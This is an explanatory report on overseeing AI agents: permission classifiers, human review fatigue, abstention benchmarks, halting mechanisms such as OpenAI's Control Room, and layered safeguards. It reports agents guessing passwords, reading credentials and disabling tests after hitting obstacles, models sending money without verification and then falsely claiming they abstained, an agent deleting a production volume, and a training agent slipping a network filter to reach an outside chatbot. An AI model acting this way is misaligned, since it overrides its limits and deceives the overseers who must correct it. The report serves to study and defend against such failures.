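Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, partly with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from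 12% to 7%.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The attacks also failed more than 99.9% of the time without the gate, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance to such attacks than of the gate's effectiveness.

Anthropic's product documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists many newer rules. By default, auto mode now blocks commands on a shared computing cluster that reach beyond the job the user named. It also blocks deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, and some large deletions when the classifier can't identify the target. When a command would discard any unsaved code changes, the software first checks whether such changes exist and tells the classifier.

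Several of these rules closely match the failures in AmPermBench, but Ji and colleagues' results are for the April version and don't measure how well the new rules work. The file-edit gap remains for most files, because edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier unless they touch a protected file, such as the agent's own settings. An agent could apparently still remove entries from an ordinary list of stored files without the classifier checking the edit.

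Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its own study found that people approved 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if this review is very different from the stream of prompts in the study.

### Designing a review that people can do

The first requirement is to ask people for approval less often. If the company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, reviewing each for ten seconds would take one person about 28 hours. Reviewing only the 80 irreversible calls, at two minutes each, would take less than three hours. Even 80 may be too many for one person, given how the testers did after 50 prompts, so software should first clear the ones that could do little harm, such as routine thank-you emails.

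Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the "span of control", a term from management research for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that a company needs to know how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and that the number should be smaller for critical work. They don't suggest a figure, and the right number surely varies with the task.

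Software then has to send the right actions to the reviewer. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes rules that always require a person's approval for certain commands, whatever the classifier decides, and stricter rules that block a command even if the user wants it. According to the documentation, an instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push until I review", is less reliable because auto mode can lose it when the software shortens a long conversation. But a rule that matches one command won't catch the same change made another way, as the file edits in AmPermBench show.

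Reviewing a plan works well for questions about purpose, such as whether the agent should touch the customer database, but it doesn't control what the agent does next. If someone had reviewed a plan for the PocketOS task, it would probably have described routine work in a staging environment, with no mention of deleting a volume. Any irreversible step that isn't in the approved plan should therefore go back to the reviewer.

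The prompt should show what the action will do. The best evidence for this comes from Wu and colleagues, whose system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. Caper records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read, and where it tried to connect. A reviewer model gets a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state.

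They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Reviewer | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Model that reads the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, predicting the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
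| The same model, shown the effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could prevent harm only by also blocking most harmless commands. Predicting the commands' effects made the model more cautious but no better at distinguishing harmful commands from harmless ones. The report added only about 12% to the cost of each task.

This method cannot test an email or a bank transfer, because the effect happens outside the isolated copy. A malicious program might also detect that it is being tested and behave well. The reviewers were language models, so the benefit for people is an inference, though a person who reads "make clean" lacks the same information.

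When a test run is impossible, the approval prompt can at least name the exact target. A reviewer learns almost nothing from "Delete volume?", but "Delete the production volume that holds all customer bookings, together with its backups?" might have stopped the PocketOS deletion. The details should come from the hosting company's records, because the agent may have mistaken production for staging.

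Approval should cover only the action it names. In auto mode, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. Likewise, approval for one deletion shouldn't carry over to the next.

Finally, the reviewer needs time and the power to refuse. The agent should not act until the reviewer answers, and silence should never count as approval. The same applies when the agent itself decides to ask for review. If a manager complains about every delay, or if the reviewer has no other way to finish the work after refusing, the reviewer will soon approve everything.

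A company can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by repeating Anthropic's experiment on them. It could occasionally show them dangerous requests that do nothing when approved, and count how many they catch. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons among the scans of real bags. These tests also make dangerous items less rare, which should help reviewers notice the real ones. They work best if managers use the results to improve the prompts rather than to punish reviewers, because reviewers who fear punishment may start refusing everything.

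### Reviewers who take the blame without having control

Some critics think a human reviewer often protects the company more than anyone else. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, even after having had little control over what happened.

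In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its backup drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. The driver had a brake pedal, and so had some control over the outcome they were blamed for, but Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly.

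In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require this oversight and concluded that people mostly can't provide what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies may do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and shifting responsibility onto the people who operate it. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its oversight works before adopting a system.

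A named reviewer is still useful. If nobody has to sign off on a large payment, nobody has a strong reason to check it, and it may be hard to find out afterwards why it went through. Whether it is fair to hold the reviewer responsible depends on how much control they had. Someone who gets four clear requests a day, sees the consequences and can refuse without penalty has real control. If the reviewer instead gets 400 fragments of code and a deadline, the blame for a missed command should fall mostly on whoever designed the process.

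Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

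Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If a system does rely on approval, a button that people click out of habit would be hard to defend as effective oversight.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as toys, that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 will not cover most of the agents described here. The high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring and the safety of power grids, but an agent that manages a small company's database or pays its suppliers would usually not be on it. The company would then have to decide how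 much control its reviewers need.

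## Stopping, asking and handing control back

A gate controls whether a single action goes ahead. The whole task may have to pause or end if the instructions are unclear, the agent is stuck, or something has already gone wrong. The agent may detect the problem and stop itself. If it doesn't, a person or another program has to stop it, and then somebody has to take over the work.

### When an agent should stop itself

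An agent abstains when it refuses a task, asks a question or holds back an action because going ahead would be wrong, harmful or unjustified. To do this well, it has to notice when information or permission is missing, or when an instruction contains a mistake. A user who writes "give Sarah a bonus" may not have said which Sarah or how much. A request to tidy a shared folder doesn't authorise the agent to delete a colleague's files. An invoice number in the instruction may belong to a different supplier.

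An agent may detect a problem only after it has acted. In one test in *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that determines whether the agent should act or abstain. In one task where it should abstain, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document, but the file labelled 2024 is listed as 2025 in the official register. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25% on average.

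| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both tasks in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have almost the same overall score, but Opus 4.7 is more cautious, so a principal would probably prefer it for irreversible work. Being good at tasks didn't make a model good at abstaining. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

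The models were also no more careful when the task would change something, abstaining correctly on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. When the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the model had seen it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, acknowledged that a verification tool was missing and transferred $500 anyway. Three models tried to send $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those that called for abstaining, the model took the action or delivered the work and then claimed to have abstained.

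Newer models may do better. Each model attempted each task only once. Language models wrote all the tasks, although three human annotators each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Abstaining was the right choice in half of the tasks, surely a far larger share than in ordinary work.

### Agents that keep going when they are stuck

An agent can also run into an obstacle that only someone else can remove. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software bugs to fix and then blocked the work, for instance by making the source code read-only. For each kind of obstacle, the paper defined in advance what an agent would have to see to know it needed help.

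In 98.6% of runs with a permanent obstacle, the agents saw enough evidence to stop, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued until they reached the limit of 80 steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Similarly, the PocketOS agent searched for another token after it hit a credential mismatch.

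Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe attempt after the evidence was in fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Having an acceptable way to give up apparently makes an agent less likely to persist or attempt something unsafe. A principal can add such a tool easily, without retraining the model.

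The tool didn't work for every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. A separate program recognised the pattern of errors and reminded the agent to review its options. In another set of tasks, this program raised the same model's handoff rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. In ten runs, the tool also led the agent to give up on faults that would have cleared after a couple of retries.

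### Pausing for a specific reason

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the usual ways of scoring agents encourage them to keep going when they are unsure. If a benchmark counts only completed tasks, an agent that guesses a missing detail may get credit, while one that asks for it gets none. The paper cites work showing that some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card number.

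Their proposal, "informed abstention", is a pause that blocks the next action, names what is missing and leads to a specific next step.

| What is missing | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the tool requires | The user hasn't said how large Sarah's bonus should be | The agent asks for exactly that detail |
| Confirmation of the current state | The agent can't tell whether a server has restarted | It runs one limited check, then continues or hands the task to a person |
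| Authority for this step | The user hasn't approved the deletion of a database | The agent states what it will delete and waits for approval |

Software around each tool enforces the pause. It checks for missing fields and tests the current state, and a separate language model judges whether the user has approved the action. Each pause also leaves a record, so staff can tell an agent that stopped for a good reason from one that crashed.

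Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this on seven models, using 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones involving personnel records and computer infrastructure. In the safe scenarios, the user had supplied whatever was missing. The table shows results for four of the models. The first number in each cell is the share of hazardous scenarios blocked, and the second is the share of safe ones completed.

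| Model | No policy | Written instruction to pause | Checks outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The written instruction made GPT-4o almost useless, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The outside checks blocked more hazardous actions for every model and let most of the safe ones through. Some of the remaining tenth may be harmless, since the researchers attribute the ceiling to scenarios where the agent refused on its own without calling a tool. But there were only 24 safe scenarios, so a score of 92% means 22 out of 24, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 99%.

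### Why an agent that asks too often loses its use

Needless pauses are a bigger problem in real work than they appear from these percentages, because most real tasks are safe. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 tasks have a dangerous gap. Checks that catch 90% of the gaps and let through 75% of the safe tasks would stop nine dangerous tasks and about 248 safe ones, so the user would answer about 27 needless questions for every useful one. If the checks let through 92% of the safe tasks, the user would still answer about nine needless questions for every useful one.

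People who answer that many questions start approving by habit, as Anthropic's testers did, so the nine useful questions may not help either. Some users will turn the questions off or stop using the agent.

On average, a question is worth asking if the chance that the agent is wrong, multiplied by the loss from being wrong, exceeds the cost of asking. If a question costs $5 of the user's time and the agent has a 2% chance of being wrong, it should ask when a mistake would cost $10,000 (an expected loss of $200) but not when a mistake would cost $100 (an expected loss of $2). Since agents' stated confidence is often unreliable, the principal should base the rule for when to ask mainly on the possible loss. An agent can usually finish the reversible parts of a task first, then ask the user all its questions at once before the first irreversible step.

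### How much an agent does before a halt takes effect

An agent that doesn't stop itself needs someone with halt authority, meaning permission to stop it and a working way to do so. In the Replit case, Lemkin had permission to order a freeze but no way to enforce it. It makes sense to let many people halt an agent but only a few restart it, because a needless halt usually does less harm than a late one. Software can have halt authority too, as in Claude Code's auto mode, which passes decisions back to the user after repeated blocks.

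The number of actions an agent takes before it stops is

rate of actions × (detection time + decision time + stop time).

Detection time runs from the first harmful action to the alert, decision time from the alert to the halt order, and stop time from the halt order until the agent can no longer act.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows how long it can take to stop an agent. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert appeared about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued until employees shut it down manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

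In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a much faster system, which it says can halt model output in its research systems within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. Monitoring models watch the reasoning and actions of the models in training, and can raise an alert or pause a job. To stop a job, they send its identifier to Control Room, which then refuses the job's next request for model output. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because a cache keeps a recent permission valid for a short time. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

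OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's wider safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that one of these safeguards automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The table applies the formula to an invented agent that takes one action every two seconds. According to TechSpot, OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and a pause if nobody can dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. The third row uses these targets.

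| Case | Time before the agent stops | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| A 35-second halt, counted from the order | 35 seconds | 17 |
| September's incident, if a 35-second halt had followed the acknowledgement | 15.6 minutes | about 470 |
| OpenAI's alert and pause targets at their limits, plus a 35-second halt | 60.6 minutes | about 1,800 |
| September's incident as it happened | 2.7 hours | about 4,900 |

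A fast halt would have cut the number of actions in September by about 90%. Nearly all of the remaining time would have been spent detecting the problem and responding to the alert, so an immediate halt would prevent only another 17 actions. If a shared fault affected 1,000 such agents at once, they would take about 17,500 actions during the 35-second halt. At Anthropic's average rate of 0.8%, about 140 of those would be irreversible.

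A halt is therefore most useful when damage builds up over many actions, though even then it can come too late, as the circuit breaker for the purchasing agents did. It is no use against damage done by a single request, such as the PocketOS deletion.

Stopping a model's output may not stop what the model has already started. If an agent has launched a script that deletes old records one by one, the script can keep running after the model stops. A complete halt also has to end such programs, cancel queued messages and payments, and revoke the agent's credentials. The company using the agent should practise this, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed when OpenAI needed it.

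### Safe states and backup controllers

Control Room fails closed, meaning that it blocks all model output in the jobs it covers if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it. This is sensible for a research job, which can usually wait, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't simply switch itself off.

The car needs a safe state that it can reach from where it is. SAE International, an engineering association, defines this "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Depending on the fault and the traffic, the car might pull onto the hard shoulder or brake in its lane. At SAE's level 4 of automation, the car has to do this without a person's help, while at level 3 it may rely on a driver who is ready to take over.

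The right safe state depends on the situation, and the system can misjudge the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit them too. The taxi stopped but wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It then tried to pull over, which is a good response to many faults, but doing so dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

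When stopping is not safe, a simpler system can take over. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A third component monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses the control laws of the older 747.

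The same idea works for some agents. Suppose an agent orders a medicine for a hospital that uses at most 40 doses a day, and deliveries take three days. The backup is a simple program that reorders a fixed amount. It has to take over while at least 120 doses remain, or the hospital may run out before the delivery arrives. If the hospital checks its stock only once a day, the threshold should be 160.

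A backup controller can't recall an email or a wire transfer, so for such actions it has to take over before the first bad one. It must also be independent of the agent. If both read the same corrupted stock figures, the backup will make the same mistake.

### Tasks that are dangerous to stop halfway

Some tasks pass through a state that is worse than either the beginning or the end. If an agent changing a traveller's flight stops after cancelling the old one but before booking the new one, the traveller has no flight. If an agent changes a shared password and stops before updating the programs that use it, those programs stop working. A company that halts its agent halfway through moving customers to a new billing system may charge some of them twice and others not at all.

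The agent can often avoid the problem by doing the destructive step last. For example, it can book the new flight before cancelling the old one, if the fare rules allow it, or keep the old password working until every program has the new one. The user may have to pay extra for this, for example by holding two fares for a few minutes.

Long jobs also need checkpoints, where the work is in a consistent state and someone else could continue it or leave it alone. Suppose an agent converts 40,000 customer records at 25 a second, which takes about 27 minutes. If it works in batches of 500, each a single transaction, it reaches a checkpoint every 20 seconds. A log outside the agent records which batches are complete. Smaller batches would let the agent stop sooner but add overhead. Other programs that use the records must be able to read both old and new ones, or even a stop between batches will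 break something.

A principal can then give two kinds of halt order. An ordinary halt lets the agent finish the current batch, while an emergency halt cuts it off immediately. The emergency halt is necessary when the agent may be compromised, because it shouldn't be trusted to finish safely. A simple program that staff have tested in advance should then complete or reverse the unfinished batch. For each stage of a job, somebody has to decide beforehand whether completing or reversing is safer. Once the old password has stopped working, for example, distributing the new one is probably faster than restoring the old one.

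### When to take over and when to hand back

After a halt or a smaller incident, the principal has to decide how long a person should stay in charge. Yan and colleagues treat this as a problem of clustered incidents, where one can lead to another. For example, a coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may cause another mistake.

They distinguish two types of incident. In a state incident, the agent has a false picture of the project, such as believing that a login is missing when it exists. In an action incident, it does or proposes something that it can't or mustn't do. They model the rate of each type with a Hawkes process, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks:

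λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(e) + Σⱼ ∫ φᵢⱼ(t − s, e) dNⱼ(s)

Here λᵢ(t) is the expected number of incidents of type i per unit of time at time t, and μᵢ is the baseline rate, which applies even without earlier incidents. For each earlier incident of type j, at time s, the integral adds a term φᵢⱼ. This term is the extra risk of type i that remains after a time t − s, and it fades over time. The variable e is the effort a person puts into checking, and the model assumes that more checking never raises the risk.

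Suppose, with invented numbers and one type of incident, that the baseline rate is 0.1 incidents an hour. Each incident adds 0.3 to the rate, and this increase is multiplied by e^(−1) every hour, a 63% drop. An incident raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.4, and an hour later it is down to 0.21. If a second incident happens then, the rate rises to 0.51. After three more hours without an incident, it falls to about 0.12, and the principal might reasonably let the agent work alone again.

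Yan and colleagues used two sets of records to check whether past incidents help predict later ones. For each set, they compared a model that used the incident history with one that used only the context, such as the task.

| Records | Data used for the comparison | Gain from using incident history |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, coding sessions | 78 sessions with 52 incidents | 10.0 nats for timing (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6) |
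| ODCV-Bench, tasks with conflicting goals | 9,017 decisions with 270 failures | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0) |

A nat is a unit of log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gave to what happened. The history raised that probability only slightly, by an average of about 0.4% per decision on ODCV-Bench and by a factor of about 1.2 per incident on AgentLogs.

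These analyses are exploratory, and the labels for the AgentLogs incidents are provisional. The clusters also don't prove that one incident causes the next, since a badly documented project could cause several separate mistakes in one session. In that case, an earlier mistake would still be a useful warning, but correcting it might not prevent the others.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy that decides how much a person should check, when the person should take over from the agent and when the agent should resume. The policy balances project quality against the person's time, risk and the number of handovers. It has been tested only in a simulation that assumed incidents cluster and checking reduces the clustering.

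| Policy | Score when the agent starts in control | Score when the person starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with a memory of incident times | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |

When the person started in control, the policy without the memory did worse than leaving the person in charge throughout, so switching control back and forth helps only if the timing is good. In an example run, the policy became more likely to take over after a cluster of incidents. As time passed without incidents, it checked less and became more likely to hand control back.

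The right amount of human control depended heavily on how many other incidents each incident was assumed to trigger. When the agent started in control, the person had control 46.4% of the time in the main test. That share fell to 0.9% when incidents triggered half as many others and rose to 73.6% when they triggered one and a half times as many. A principal would have to estimate the triggering effect from their own records, and most won't have enough incidents to do so.

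The model assumes that the supervisor sees every incident promptly and that earlier incidents make later ones more frequent but no more severe. Both simplifications matter especially for irreversible work, and OpenAI's 12-minute delay shows that the first is optimistic. The policy sets only the rate of switching, so even an urgent takeover happens after a random delay. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which the model leaves out. If the first incident is a disaster, no policy based on earlier incidents can prevent it.

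### Whether people are ready to take over

A takeover also requires someone who can still do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need while leaving them the cases that the machine can't handle. If an agent handles 40 cases a day and hands over one in 1,000, a person steps in about once every 25 days. If five people share the duty, each steps in about once every 125 days, probably on a hard case.

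Studies in other fields suggest that the worry is justified. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Someone who takes over from a software agent mostly needs these thinking skills.

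In a more recent example from medicine, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the decline.

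People also need time to understand the situation. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a driving simulator study, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation handed back control. A software task can have hours of history, and the person may not have seen any of it.

Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 reports that agents wrote when asking for help. Nearly all clearly described the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress. For example, a report might omit which changes the agent had already made or tested. The next person could then repeat a payment or build on an untested change. A handover form with required fields for finished work, unfinished work and test results would help. The system should fill in as much of the form as possible from its own logs,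 because the agent's account may be wrong, as it was at Replit.

Regular practice is the most direct way to keep staff skilled. The company with 40 cases a day could have staff do two of them by hand. If delegation saves $200 a case, this costs $400 a day. Staff should also rehearse a full takeover, including at night and without the agent's help, and time how long it takes. If they need two hours to understand the job, the safe state has to last at least that long.

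## How the safeguards combine and what risk remains

Recovery, containment, review and fallback each deal with only some failures, so a careful principal uses several. The simplest way to estimate the share of failures that gets past all of them is to multiply the safeguards' failure rates.

### Multiplying through the chain

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a year that look irreversible, and 0.5% of them are wrong. A gate checks every action, and staff repair 70% of the failures that get past it. Some actions that look irreversible turn out to be repairable, as at Replit and PocketOS. The table uses two of auto mode's published miss rates, 11% for clearly dangerous commands and 81% for actions that go beyond an ambiguous request.

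| | Gate that misses 11% | Gate that misses 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong actions that pass the gate | 5.5 | 40.5 |
| Failures left after recovery | 1.7 | 12 |

These numbers are only illustrations. The miss rates come from two very different tests, and the error and recovery rates are assumptions.

Even with the better gate, the company has about an 81% chance of at least one unrepaired failure in a year. To cut that chance to 10%, the company would have to reduce the expected number of unrepaired failures to about one-sixteenth of its current level. Halving the error rate, the miss rate and the share of failures that staff can't repair would reduce it to one-eighth, and the company would then have to halve one of the three again.

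The calculation also leaves out the size of each failure, which containment can limit.

Multiplying also assumes that each safeguard works as well on the failures that reach it as on failures in general. This is usually too optimistic, because the failures that reach the second safeguard are those that were hard for the first to catch. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong actions are obvious mistakes and ten follow from ambiguous instructions. The gate catches 99% of the obvious mistakes and 49% of the others. Staff can repair 85% of the obvious mistakes but only 10% of the others, because nobody notices the rest until the backups have expired. The averages are still 89% and 70%, but about 4.7 failures remain instead of 1.7, nearly all from ambiguous instructions.

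### Checks that miss the same things

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all 1,053, so they were less useful where the classifier needed help. Adding a person to the classifier would have cut the misses from 116 to 110, whereas multiplying the two miss rates predicts 100. With only six catches, the true catch rate for these commands could be between about 2% and 11%, but the gap from 13.6% is probably not due to chance.

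*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for several kinds of gate, using 560 actions that a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and give a verdict.

| Pair of gates | Separate miss rates | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
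|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent gates would give the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds much less than a full gate. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 independent gates, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1.

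Using judges from different companies barely helped. A DeepSeek judge overlapped with the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as Anthropic's models overlapped with each other. Improving one gate can also fail to improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting a referral to a human as a miss), but they caught nothing that a set of three judges had let through.

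A principal needs to do more than add some rules. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems, which they weren't written for. Of 558 risky commands that another team collected, the rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the gates. Yang stresses that finding no overlap between rules and judges doesn't establish that they are independent.

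A principal should also check whether referrals to a human are counted as catches in a published miss rate. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. If the human caught only 13.6% of the referrals, as Anthropic's testers did with their commands, the miss rate would be 8.7%.

### One cause, several failures

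Safeguards often fail together because they depend on the same thing. For example, the agent, the classifier and a human reviewer may all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

Another common cause is using the same model family for the agent and the gate. If the agent mistakes a production database for a test copy because of its name, a gate built on a similar model may make the same mistake. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite a study of over 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They sensibly recommend using different models, especially for checking work, but Yang's results suggest that changing the kind of check helps more than changing the model.

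A single credential can also defeat two safeguards. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing its database, and its backup has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both in a year is 1 in 10,000. But if the agent's token can also delete the backup, and 10% of the events that destroy the database destroy the backup too, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. Reliability engineers call that 10% the beta factor, and in this example it adds far more risk than the backup's own 1% failure rate.

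HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises chemical plants to keep protective systems sufficiently independent of the systems that control the process. Engineers can separate them physically, build them with different technology, and give them separate power supplies and maintenance. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a gate that runs on a separate system, uses different credentials, and gets its facts from a source other than the agent.

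A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing, and a single mistake could then cause a disaster. Suppose a backup system breaks silently once every two years on average. It will be out of order about 2% of the time if staff test it every month, and about 21% of the time if they test it once a year.

### How aviation and industry set acceptable risk

The worse a failure would be, the less often safety-critical industries allow it to happen. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sets such limits in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

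| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

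According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate.

A company could divide its own allowance in the same way. Suppose it can accept one disastrous failure in ten years and has identified ten ways for one to happen. It can then accept each kind of failure once in 100 years, or once in a million actions if its agents take 10,000 a year. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 3 million trials without a failure to show this for each of the ten.

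Industrial plants grade protective functions, such as a valve that shuts off gas when the pressure gets too high, by safety integrity level (SIL). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis* lists four levels, starting with SIL 1, where the function fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. Each level is ten times stricter than the last, so at SIL 4 the function fails between 0.001% and 0.01% of those times. For systems that work continuously, HSE says nobody can claim fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours.

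A gate in front of an agent resembles a safety function. Auto mode's 11% miss rate on clearly dangerous commands is slightly too high for SIL 1, and its 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests is far too high. Even a 5% miss rate wouldn't be enough by itself to qualify, because the standard also covers how engineers design, test and maintain the system.

The lower levels are at least practical to test, because a tester can feed dangerous actions directly to a gate without waiting for an agent to produce them. A gate that stops 300 dangerous actions in a row has shown a miss rate below 1%, the limit for SIL 2, provided that those actions resemble the ones it will face in use.

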